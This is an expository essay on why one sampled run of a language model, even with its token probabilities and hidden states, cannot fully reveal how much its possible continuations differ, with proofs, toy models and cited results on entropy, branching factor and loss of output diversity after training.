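# Why one run of a language model does not show how its possible continuations differ

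## How one prompt leads to many possible continuations

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A sampling procedure picks one fragment, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text. The process repeats on the longer text until the answer ends. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers, and the wording of one answer does not show how likely the other was.

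Users mostly see one answer per question. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, and one of them called it "a huge problem" that an output from one model might just as well have come from another. An observer with access to the model's internals can also examine the probabilities behind each word and the activity inside the network. Some hold that even these measurements, taken from a single run, cannot show how far other answers would have differed, or whether a change to the model has removed those other answers, because variation is a property of the whole range of possible answers rather than of any single one.

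### From a prompt to a run

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In one forward pass, the network processes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations, called the hidden state, at each token position. Within a layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens and a feedforward step transforms the result. The hidden state has the same length at every layer. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the hidden state into next-token probabilities. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis that uses hidden states to estimate uncertainty, focuses on the last layer because its hidden state reflects all the computation that precedes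 those probabilities.

In the usual idealised description, the only randomness is in choosing a token after each forward pass. *Heads or Tails* (2025) describes text generation as a next-token distribution and a sampling function, which takes that distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. A run, or trial, is one complete continuation produced this way. Two runs from the same prompt therefore begin with the same hidden states over the prompt and the same probabilities for the first token. They diverge at the first position where the random numbers select different tokens, and after that the model processes different text in each run.

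The probability of a whole continuation y, given a prompt x, follows from the chain rule:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short answer had probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer would have probability 0.36. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) counts the end of the text as one more choice with its own probability, so that the model defines a distribution over complete texts of any length. Drawing tokens one at a time from left to right then produces each text with the probability given by the chain rule. This distribution is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens alone.

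Operators can sharpen or flatten the next-token probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, a token v with probability p(v) gets the new probability

p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Take two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero the likeliest token always wins (greedy decoding) and every run comes out the same. As T grows without limit all tokens become equally likely and the text turns to noise. Many experiments also use top-p sampling, which discards the unlikely tail of the distribution and keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach a total probability p. How far two runs differ is therefore a fact about a model, a prompt and the sampling settings taken together, and a comparison of a model before and after some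 change makes sense only if the settings stay put.

Each run is also independent of the others. A user who regenerates a response ten times gets ten different strings, but *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* points out that they often repeat one idea in slightly different words, because nothing in the sampling procedure discourages repetition. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Of the 750 responses, 604 mentioned a river. Measuring how much such a set of texts varies requires first deciding what counts as a difference.

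### Properties of the whole distribution

An ensemble property is a quantity that depends on the whole distribution over continuations of a prompt, such as the chance that a model will answer "yes". The length and correctness of a particular answer are not ensemble properties, since a reader can determine both from that answer alone.

The ensemble property of most interest for the present question is cross-trial divergence: the expected difference, on a stated measure, between two independent runs from the same prompt. In symbols,

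D = E[d(y, y′)]

where y and y′ are the two runs and d is the measure of difference. The simplest choice sets d to 1 if the final answers differ and to 0 if they agree. D is then the probability that two runs disagree, which equals 1 − Σₐ p(a)², with p(a) the probability of answer a. Ten equally likely answers give D = 0.9. Two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give D = 0.18.

The name has no settled use in the literature, but the quantity is old. *Information as Distinctions* (2013) traces the 0-or-1 version to the statistician Corrado Gini and the version with graded distances to C. R. Rao, who introduced it in 1982 as quadratic entropy. Ecologists use it to describe the average dissimilarity between two species drawn at random from a community. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) derives that if d is the squared distance between two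 vectors, D is twice the variance of those vectors. The same holds for texts once a network called an embedding model has mapped them to vectors by meaning. In language processing, *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) treats the average distance between pairs of outputs as a family of measures, with distances that range from word overlap to a model's judgement of whether one sentence entails another.

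How much the continuations appear to differ depends heavily on the choice of d. A researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog was always named Fido. D is high if d compares plots and zero if it compares names. Distances in meaning also need a point of reference, because a modest distance between two embeddings may separate completely different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, the median was still 0.70–0.72, where identical texts score 1.

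D compresses the variation into one number. The outcome distribution keeps the detail by giving the probability of each possible final answer or action, over all continuations from a given point. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) define it formally in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They represent the outcome of each continuation as a vector and average these vectors, weighted by the token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, each vector has a 1 at the chosen answer and zeros elsewhere. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses a similar method for scientific questions. It combines token probabilities into probabilities of continuations, then groups the continuations by meaning.

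The "given point" may lie partway through a run. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of asking a model who the British head of state is. The model might begin its reasoning with the current year, then answer Queen Elizabeth if it wrote "2021" or King Charles if it wrote "2024". Before the year appears, the outcome distribution includes both names. Immediately afterwards, nearly all the probability is on one of them. A token like this, where another likely choice would lead to a different outcome, is called a fork. With the 0-or-1 measure, D can be calculated from the outcome distribution at the prompt, but not the other way round. If a model moves from an even split between X and Y to an even split between X and Z, its outcome distribution changes but D stays the same.

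Erasure is a fall in cross-trial divergence that results from a change in the model's weights or context, while single outputs still look normal. Further training is a likely cause. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* notes that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, are particularly prone to collapse toward a few likely outputs even where many would be valid. A fall in divergence is not always a defect, since every run should give the same answer to an arithmetic problem.

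### What a single run records

The record of a run is everything that an observer can measure while the model produces it: the tokens, their probabilities (including those of tokens the sampler passed over) and the hidden states. A single-pass internal metric is a number computed from that record. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, survey methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and draw the line in the same place, between single-pass methods, for which one generation or one forward pass suffices, and consensus-based methods, which compare several generated answers. The usual single-pass metrics are these:

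| Metric | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | The full next-token distribution at a position, as −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v); often averaged over the run |
| Surprisal | The probability of the token or text that the run actually produced, as −log p |
| Perplexity | The same probabilities, as the exponential of the average surprisal per token |
| Hidden-state geometry | Lengths, distances and angles of the hidden-state vectors |
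| Change across layers | The path of a representation from the first layer to the last: size, direction and straightness of its steps |
| Probe output | A hidden state, which a small trained classifier or regressor converts into a score |

The first three look alike but differ in how much of the predictive distribution they use. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) stresses that perplexity depends on the path the sampler took, while entropy uses the whole predictive distribution at each step. Two prompts with one-token answers show the difference. The first has ten equally likely answers, and the second has the 0.9 and 0.1 split from above. If the run on the second prompt produces the rarer answer, surprisal is log 10 for both prompts, although D is 0.9 for the first and 0.18 for the second. Token entropy distinguishes them, at 2.30 for the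 first and 0.33 for the second (in natural logarithms).

The metrics on hidden states are more varied. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) averages the hidden states over all token positions at each layer and follows the average from the input to the final layer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) reduces such a path to eleven features, including the relative size of each layer's update and how directly the path approaches its end point. It then passes these features to a linear probe, so a single method can belong to both of the last two rows of the table.

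Most of these tools are meant to score how far to trust an answer, not to measure D. How far an answer can be trusted does not always match how much the possible answers vary. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. If a model can name N suitable animals and all are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N and a surprisal of log N, so the model appears less certain the more suitable animals it can name. The opposite happens with ambiguous questions, where a model may give a confident answer based on the same reading every time.

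### A small case, and the claim in two strengths

Suppose a prompt asks for one example of something, X and Y are both correct answers, and a model gives each with probability 0.5. Two independent runs produce X then Y with probability 0.25 and Y then X with probability 0.25, so the probability that they differ, D, is 0.5. If further training makes the model always answer X, D falls to 0. A grader who reads answers one at a time would give full marks both before and after this training, and each X would look the same as it did before.

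An observer may or may not be able to detect the change from the rest of the record. If the answer is the first token, its entropy drops from log 2, about 0.69, to zero, and an observer who knows the earlier value will notice. Suppose instead that the model first writes a few sentences of reasoning and the choice between X and Y happens somewhere in them. The entropy at the answer would then be close to zero both before and after the training, because, as Bigelow and colleagues note, the last tokens of an answer are nearly certain given the text before them. The entropy of the earlier tokens is hard to interpret, because the wording can vary as much when it always leads to one answer as when it can lead to two.

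The claim that one run cannot show cross-trial divergence therefore has a strict version and a weaker one. The strict version is that no function of one run's record can give the divergence, D. Two situations with identical records but different values of D would prove this, at least for those situations, and a function that always gave the right value would disprove it. The function may use only the record, because someone who also has the weights can restart the model and generate as many continuations as they like, and is then no longer relying on a single run.

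The weaker claim is that the usual metrics do not reliably measure the property. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds can vary with the model, the task and the metric. It could be true even if some cleverer function of the record measured the property reliably. To detect erasure, a monitor must also distinguish a value of D that has fallen from one that was always low. A model that has settled on one reading of an ambiguous question would look the same to the monitor in both cases.

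One view is that a single run is not enough to show how continuations differ. Reif and colleagues describe each output as a single sample from a broad distribution, which does not show the distribution's common patterns or rare exceptions. A stricter version of this view applies to the entire record of a run, not only its text. Another view is that the hidden states already contain the information needed. All runs from a prompt share the forward pass over that prompt, so its hidden states might well contain information about every direction the text could take, and a probe might extract it. Ou and colleagues list several methods of this kind, including probes for semantic entropy, the entropy over the meanings of sampled answers.

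The third view is that researchers have to resample, which means generating new continuations from the prompt or from a point partway through a run. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Thought Branches* for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They think studying a single chain is inadequate. They concede that nobody can specify the full distribution, and they estimate the part they need by generating 100 continuations per sentence. The second and third views could each be partly right. For instance, a probe might work well on the model researchers built it for but fail after that model is trained further.

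## The case that a record of one run is not enough

Three arguments, each with its own premises, support the strict claim that no function of one run's record can give D. The simplest compares two toy models.

### The unseen branch

Model A answers a question in two tokens. It writes L or R with probability 0.5 each, then answers X after L and Y after R. Model B also writes L or R with probability 0.5 each, but then always answers X. If d compares final answers, D is 0.5 for A, because two runs give different answers half the time, and 0 for B, because every run gives the same answer.

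Suppose a run begins with L. Both models leave the same record: an even split at the first token, then the token L, then X with probability 1. A function of that record must therefore return the same value for both models, although D is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The best compromise is 0.25, which is off by 0.25 for each model. A run that begins with R distinguishes the two models, because A then answers Y. But it still does not determine D for A, because a model that answers Y after either token would leave the same record and has a D of 0.

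The hidden states can match as well. A and B might differ only in the output weights of one feedforward unit, which is active only when the latest token is R. Those weights raise the probability of Y in A and of X in B. The unit is inactive while the network processes the prompt or the token L, so every hidden state there is the same in A and B. Any probe on the prompt's hidden states therefore gives the same reading for both. D depends on both the hidden states at the prompt and the weights that will process later tokens.

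The argument fails if the weights never change. With the weights and sampling settings fixed, D depends only on the prompt, so some function of the prompt's hidden states must give the right value for every prompt, even if no one can compute it. The unseen branch is a problem for a reader that has to work across several sets of weights. Erasure through further training is such a case because it changes the weights.

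Forks are fairly common in real models. Bigelow and colleagues found single tokens in GPT-3.5's output after which the model's confidence in a final answer jumped from low to high. But the construction does not show that training produces pairs like A and B, where one side of a fork is unchanged and the other is rewritten.

### One draw from a distribution

An observer often has only the text. In one experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a job candidate, and ran each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts they selected because the answers varied, the model answered yes in 46.3% of runs on average. At that rate, two runs of the same prompt would give different answers almost half the time, but a single "yes" could also come from a prompt that always gets that answer.

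An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over repeated runs, whatever the true distribution. No function of one text is an unbiased estimate of D. Let g be any fixed score that an observer computes from a text y. Its average over runs is

E[g(y)] = Σ p(y) g(y)

which is linear in the probabilities. D is quadratic in them. With two possible answers, X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p,

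D = 2p(1 − p)

If the model always answers X, then D is 0, so g(X) must be 0. If it always answers Y, g(Y) must be 0 for the same reason. The average of g is then 0 for every p, but D is 0.5 when p is 0.5.

More generally, *U-centering as subset ANOVA* (2026) proves that the expectation of any statistic of n yes/no observations is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, even if the statistic uses extra randomness. Since p(1 − p) has degree 2, estimating it without bias needs two observations. *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) covers distributions with more outcomes, where a polynomial of degree d generally has no unbiased estimator from fewer than d samples. The underlying theory goes back to Halmos's *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (1946). His theorem, as stated in *On Limiting Distributions Of Estimation Of Central Moments* (2008), is that a quantity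 has an unbiased estimator if and only if it is the expectation of some function of a fixed number of independent draws.

Two runs are enough to estimate D, because D is defined as the average difference between two runs. For larger samples, *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) estimates the chance of a match by dividing the number of matching pairs by the total number of pairs. A single run contains no pairs, so the formula gives 0/0.

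The same difficulty arises in training a predictor of D. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) examines which quantities a predictor can learn by minimising a loss, a penalty that compares its output with observed samples. One example is Σₐ p(a)², the chance that two draws match, which is 1 − D. If each penalty uses one sample, the predictor has to output enough numbers to describe the whole distribution, which is nine for a question with ten possible answers, but one number is enough if each penalty uses two samples. The two-sample loss is (r − m)², where r is the prediction and m is 1 if the samples match and 0 if not. Its average is lowest when r equals the true chance of a match.

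In their ecological example, a researcher who wants to know how species diversity depends on climate would first have to model the abundance of every species in each region if predictions were scored against single sightings. With pairs of sightings, the researcher could model diversity directly. Similarly, training a probe for D on sampled answers requires at least two runs per prompt or a model of the whole distribution, even though the trained probe may read only a single forward pass.

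One answer from each of many prompts may not help either. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that gives a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast, for a large set of X-rays that it cannot tell apart. Every scan in the set may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast while the other half clearly do not. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels split evenly in either case, however many scans there are. A second independent label for each scan distinguishes the two cases, because the two labels disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never disagree if they are clear.

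The same applies to a thousand prompts that an observer cannot tell apart. If the model is evenly split between X and Y on each prompt, D averages 0.5. If it always answers X on half of the prompts and always Y on the rest, D is 0 on every prompt. In both cases, one answer per prompt gives about 500 of each. Ahdritz and colleagues stress the condition that the predictor cannot tell the cases apart. An observer who could sort the prompts by some visible feature, such as their wording, might find that one group always gets X, which would reduce the difficulty.

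Being right on average for every possible distribution is also a strict standard. Someone who knows how a model usually behaves can make a decent guess about how its continuations differ from one text, for instance when that text hedges between two answers. The proof also assumes that g is fixed in advance and takes only the text as input. If g also used the text's probability, its average would no longer be linear in the distribution, so the proof would not cover it.

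### A fixed amount of computation per pass

For a fixed model, the prompt's hidden states determine D. The third argument is that a reader at the first forward pass may still be unable to compute D from them, because one pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify that limit. They break the network's computation into elementary operations that combine at most two numbers, and count the steps in the longest chain where each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps. For a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the chain in one pass grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with the length of the text.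 They calculated upper bounds for four of Google's Gemma 3 models at maximum text length, ranging from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Text length accounts for only 340 of those 11,662 steps.

A long run involves many more sequential steps of computation than a single pass. Each pass's input includes the tokens chosen after earlier passes, so an answer after 5,000 tokens of reasoning may depend on 5,000 passes in sequence. A probe on the first pass has only the steps of that pass, plus the few the probe adds.

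Suppose a model chooses at random between two methods for a long calculation, and each method always gives the same result. D is 0 if the two results agree and 0.5 if they do not. To find D, a reader at the first pass has to determine whether the two calculations agree before the model has done either. The full record of a finished run would contain the steps of only one calculation.

Complexity theory gives some reason to think that such tasks can be too deep for one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, such as planning a series of actions under uncertainty. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar result that, under a standard conjecture, a constant-depth transformer cannot construct a valid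 chain of logical deductions.

The number of possible continuations is a further obstacle. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". Computing this exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all texts that end that way, and their number grows exponentially with the length. Access to the model's weights does not remove this problem in general.

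Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove this with a model built from a logical formula. The model first writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5, which set the formula's m variables to true or false. The text ends at the next step if those values satisfy the formula, and otherwise continues for one more token. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, but the chance that the text ends early is the share of all 2^m settings that satisfy the formula. Counting those settings is #P-hard, which means that an efficient way to count them would also give an efficient way to solve a whole class of counting problems, and no such method is known.

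The construction is like models A and B but with many more branches. While the model writes its bits, the token probabilities are the same for every formula with m variables. A run then shows whether one setting satisfies the formula, out of 1,048,576 settings if there are 20 variables. If s is the share of settings that satisfy it, and the outcome is whether the text ends early, D is 2s(1 − s). An exact value of D would therefore give the number of settings in each of two groups, those that satisfy the formula and those that do not, but not which number belongs to which group.

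This result concerns exact answers in the worst case. An approximate answer can be easy to get, since a thousand runs of the same model would estimate s with a standard error of at most 0.016. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports a similar contrast for the probability of a string summed over all the ways to divide it into tokens. Computing that probability exactly is #P-hard, but estimates from samples usually converged. So this kind of hardness does not rule out estimation from several runs.

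A reader at the first pass might also be able to tell that D is 0 for an arithmetic problem without working out the answer, if it can detect that the model reliably gets such problems right. The model's answer may also be fixed early, so that the reasoning it then writes does not change it. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) offers a more general approximation. It runs the language model once on the text so far, and a small trained component converts the resulting hidden state into the starting point of a hidden Markov model, a simpler sequence model in which summing over all continuations takes little computation. The accuracy of the result is limited by how closely the simpler model matches the original. The fixed-depth argument therefore makes a perfect general reader unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a rough one that works on familiar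 kinds of prompt.

The amount of sequential computation a probe can draw on before any readable text appears also depends on the architecture. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related measure of depth mostly follows the number of layers in openly available models and has grown slowly in recent years. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But it warns that designs which feed hidden states back into the network without first turning them into text could greatly increase depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates a bound of 608,016 steps for DiffusionGemma, which repeatedly revises a block of text, against 21,235 for the corresponding standard model. The larger figure assumes that people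 cannot interpret what passes between revisions. If they can, it falls to 23,571.

### Erasure at the fork and on the untaken branch

Further training could remove the variation in model A in more than one way. It might turn A into B, which still writes L or R but no longer gives the answer Y, or into a model C that always writes L.

| Model | First token | Answer after L | Answer after R | Entropy of first token | D |
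|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L or R, 0.5 each | X | Y | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| B | L or R, 0.5 each | X | X | 1 bit | 0 |
| C | always L | X | Y, but never reached | 0 bits | 0 |

The change from A to C happens at the fork. Every run passes through the fork, so an observer who knows the earlier entropy can detect the change from one run of C. The weights can still produce the answer Y, though, and it would come back if someone wrote R into the text by hand.

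The change from A to B happens after R, so a run that takes L does not show it. Even a run that takes R shows it only to someone who knows that A used to answer Y there, because X is also a correct answer. Half of all runs in this example take R, so someone who sampled several runs would soon see one. If R had a probability of only 0.05, none of ten runs would take it about 60% of the time, though the loss in D would also be smaller, at 0.095.

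*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a monitor may miss a failure. The blindness is structural if no function of the available signals could detect the failure, and incidental if some function could but nobody uses it. An observer with one run that took L is structurally blind to the change from A to B. The same observer could detect the change from A to C by tracking entropy, so missing it would be incidental. This classification depends on which signals count as available, since a second run that happened to take R would be another signal.

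Bajaj also cites a case from a study of AI agents by Pandey, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Accuracy failed to show the change only because of the choice of measure, since a measure of diversity did show it. The case is good evidence that a model can lose variation while its scores stay steady. It is weaker evidence for the strict claim, because the measure that stayed flat was accuracy, not a measure of the hidden states.

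The toy models assign some probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which real models do not, but this matters little. If A and B each gave their preferred answer with probability 0.999, D would be 0.5 for A and 0.002 for B, and a run of L then X would still produce identical records.

The other idealisation is more serious. The construction changes weights that have no effect until R appears, but ordinary training adjusts weights that the model uses for almost every text, which slightly changes every activation. The records of an L run before and after ordinary training would therefore differ, and the proof would no longer apply because it requires identical records. A monitor would still have to recognise which small differences accompany a loss of alternatives, because harmless training also produces small differences.

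## What the token probabilities of one run do show

The proof that one text cannot give an unbiased estimate of D covers only scores that ignore how probable the text was. The record of a run includes that probability. The main exception to the strict claim is that, with this probability, a single run gives unbiased estimates of the entropy of the distribution over texts and of the chance that two runs produce exactly the same text.

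### Two unbiased estimates

Let y be the text of one run and p(y) its probability. The average surprisal over runs is

E[−log p(y)] = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

and the right-hand side is the definition of entropy. For the probability itself,

E[p(y)] = Σ p(y)²

which is the chance that two independent runs match. It follows that 1 − p(y) is an unbiased estimate of D if d counts any difference in the text as a difference.

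Suppose a model can produce only two texts, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A run then gives a p(y) of 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise. The average p(y) is 0.82, which is 1 minus the true D of 0.18, but no single run gives that value.

This method helps little with answers, as the toy models A and B show. They give the same answer after L but different answers after R. A produces the texts LX and RY, and B produces LX and RX, each with probability 0.5. Every run of either model therefore has a probability of 0.5 and a surprisal of 1 bit, which is the entropy of an even choice between two options. Both values are exactly right for the texts of both models, but D over final answers is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. To use the same method on answers, an observer would need the total probability of the run's answer, added up over every text that leads to it. The record contains the probability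 of only one such text, unless the run starts with the answer.

### Adding up entropies along the path

The next-token entropies give a further estimate of the same total. By the chain rule, the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Given the text before position t, the average surprisal of the next token is the entropy of the next-token distribution there. Replacing each token's surprisal with that entropy therefore leaves the expected total unchanged:

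h(y) = Σₜ H(Yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), and E[h(y)] = H(Y)

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) calls h the realized entropy and uses it as an unbiased estimator of the entropy of the whole generation process. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) proves the result for texts of varying length by treating the end of the text as another possible outcome at each step. The total entropy is then the sum of the entropy of the length and the entropy of the content given the length.

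Suppose a model writes L with probability 1/3 and stops, or writes R with probability 2/3 and then adds one of two equally likely tokens. It can produce three texts, each with probability 1/3, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The surprisal of the text is 1.58 bits on every run. The sum of next-token entropies is 0.92 bits on a run that writes L and 1.92 bits on a run that writes R, which averages to 1.58 because R is twice as likely. Surprisal therefore varies less between runs in this example, but in others the sum of entropies varies less, because it averages over the possible tokens at each step instead of using only the one the sampler picked.

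### What a long run converges to

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any one run. For some sources, a longer run fixes this. The asymptotic equipartition property is a law of large numbers for surprisal. If a source is stationary and ergodic, the average surprisal per symbol along one sequence converges to the entropy rate, which is the source's entropy per symbol, as the sequence gets longer. A source is stationary if its statistics do not depend on the position in the sequence, and ergodic, roughly, if one long sequence passes through all the source's behaviour in the right proportions.

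A biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 meets both conditions. Its entropy is 0.469 bits per toss. A sequence of 10,000 tosses contains close to 9,000 heads, so its average surprisal is 0.469 bits with a standard deviation of about 0.01. One sequence is therefore enough to measure the entropy rate well. Almost every sequence the coin produces has about the same probability, which is where the word "equipartition" comes from.

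One run usually gives a poor estimate of the chance that two runs match. For 100 tosses, the chance that two sequences are identical is 0.82¹⁰⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. A typical sequence has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, some 300,000 times smaller. The estimate from p(y) is still right on average, but only because a few very probable sequences, such as 100 heads, offset the low estimates from the others. This makes little practical difference for language models. A text with 200 bits of surprisal has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so 1 − p(y), the estimated chance that two answers differ, is practically 1 for any long answer and would remain so if half the possible answers were removed.

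Written language seems to behave somewhat like the coin. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates entropy per token for 925 fiction stories from their perplexity under a language model. The estimates scatter around a common value, and they scatter less for longer stories. But these are different stories in one genre, not repeated runs from one prompt.

Text that a language model generates is neither stationary nor ergodic, as Yang and colleagues point out. An early token can change everything after it. They prove that average surprisal converges to the average of the next-token entropies along the same path. At each position, the difference between the surprisal of the chosen token and the entropy of the distribution it came from is zero on average, given the text so far. The differences at separate positions are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of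 their sum grows at most in proportion to the length N. The variance of their average is then at most C/N for some constant C, which goes to zero as N grows.

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses this agreement between surprisal and entropy to test whether a given model wrote a text. It calculates both quantities for the text under that model and attributes the text to the model if they differ by less than a threshold. The test can show that a text is typical of the path it took, but not whether other paths have the same entropy.

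Suppose half of a model's runs enter a mode in which every token is certain, at 0 bits per token, and the other half enter a mode with 2 bits per token. The average over the ensemble is 1 bit per token (plus a single bit for the choice of mode, which is negligible in a long text), but one run's average tends to 0 or 2. As an estimate of the ensemble average, it is unbiased, but its standard deviation is 1 bit per token however long the run is. Surprisal and next-token entropy agree in both modes, so their agreement does not show that a run's average is close to the ensemble average. If further training removed the 2-bit mode, a run in the 0-bit mode could look the same as before.

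Real models show a milder version of this. Cheng and colleagues measured how entropy per token varies with answer length among runs from the same prompt. On coding prompts, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a correlation of −0.41, so its longer answers tended to have less entropy per token. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.61. In both cases, short and long runs would give systematically different estimates for the same prompt.

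### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues use these results to measure how concentrated a model's output is. Their branching factor is

B = exp(H(Y)/N)

where H is in natural logarithms and N is the length of the text. If every token were an even choice among B options, a text of N tokens would have the same entropy as the model's actual output. A branching factor of 1 means there is no choice at all, and 0.5 bits per token gives a branching factor of about 1.4.

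The experiments tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, news articles, stories, texts that had to avoid banned words, and random strings. The result for each prompt was an average over 50 runs at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Short outputs were measured by adding up the next-token entropies. Longer ones were measured with surprisal instead, which takes less computation because it needs only the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

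Alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the start of the output, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2. Cheng and colleagues compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four kinds of task, with 100 runs for each of 100 prompts, and found falls of 6% to 82% across all twelve comparisons. These are fairly small open models, so the size of the drop may be different in current frontier models, but these results are good evidence that token probabilities can show a large, general narrowing.

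Yang and colleagues suggest that the surprisal of a single typical sequence may be enough to estimate the entropy of a model's outputs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the spread of the average surprisal per token shrank quickly as outputs grew longer. This works if different paths have similar entropies, which the theorem does not guarantee. They also report that estimates from few samples are too low, and that the estimated entropy rose as they increased the number of runs from 4 to 64. This is probably because a few rare paths have very high entropy. Most small samples miss these paths and give estimates that are too low, while the occasional sample that includes one gives an estimate that is much too high. The effect cannot be a bias in the strict sense, because an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased for any number of runs.

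Entropy also tends to fall during a run for reasons unrelated to any loss of alternatives from training. Yang and colleagues saw the branching factor decline even when the prompt was a random string. When they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then generally declined again as the model continued. The decline occurred in both base and aligned models. Low entropy late in a run is therefore normal, and testing whether training removed alternatives requires comparing the same positions in similar contexts.

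Even an accurate branching factor may be a poor guide to how much the answers vary. Yang and colleagues call it a strong predictor of how stable a model's accuracy is across repeated samples, and among models of the same size, those with lower branching factors did have less variable accuracy on science and mathematics questions. But the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama both had a branching factor of 1.23, while the standard deviation of accuracy with one answer per question was 27.1 for the smaller version and 14.3 for the larger.

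### Wording counts as variety

If the final answer A can be read off the text Y, the entropy of the text has two parts:

H(Y) = H(A) + H(Y | A)

The total entropy of a model's continuations is the entropy of the answers plus the average entropy of the wording once the answer is settled. Surprisal and summed next-token entropies estimate only this total, so a high estimate does not show that the answers differ. A model that always gives the same answer in one of 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of about 10 bits, while a model that gives two answers equally often, each with a fixed wording, has an entropy of 1 bit.

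In a medical example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, the phrases "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same judgement about a patient. With one prompt the model might give them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and with an equivalent prompt 0.20 and 0.40. Their combined probability is 0.60 both times, but the surprisal of "urgent review" rises from 1.15 to 2.32 bits. Grouping the phrases by meaning would remove this difference, but the record of one run does not list every phrase in the group.

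Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe two distributions in which the one with the higher branching factor has the less diverse samples. The first splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms with nearly identical continuations, so its branching factor is 2 although the samples hardly differ. The second puts 0.99 on one token and 0.01 on a token that leads somewhere completely different, so its branching factor is close to 1. They count the second as highly diverse because the rare sample is so unlike the rest. The contrast is weaker when diversity is measured by D, since two runs of the second distribution take different branches only about 2% of the time. The first example is more damaging because the branching factor indicates variety where there is almost none.

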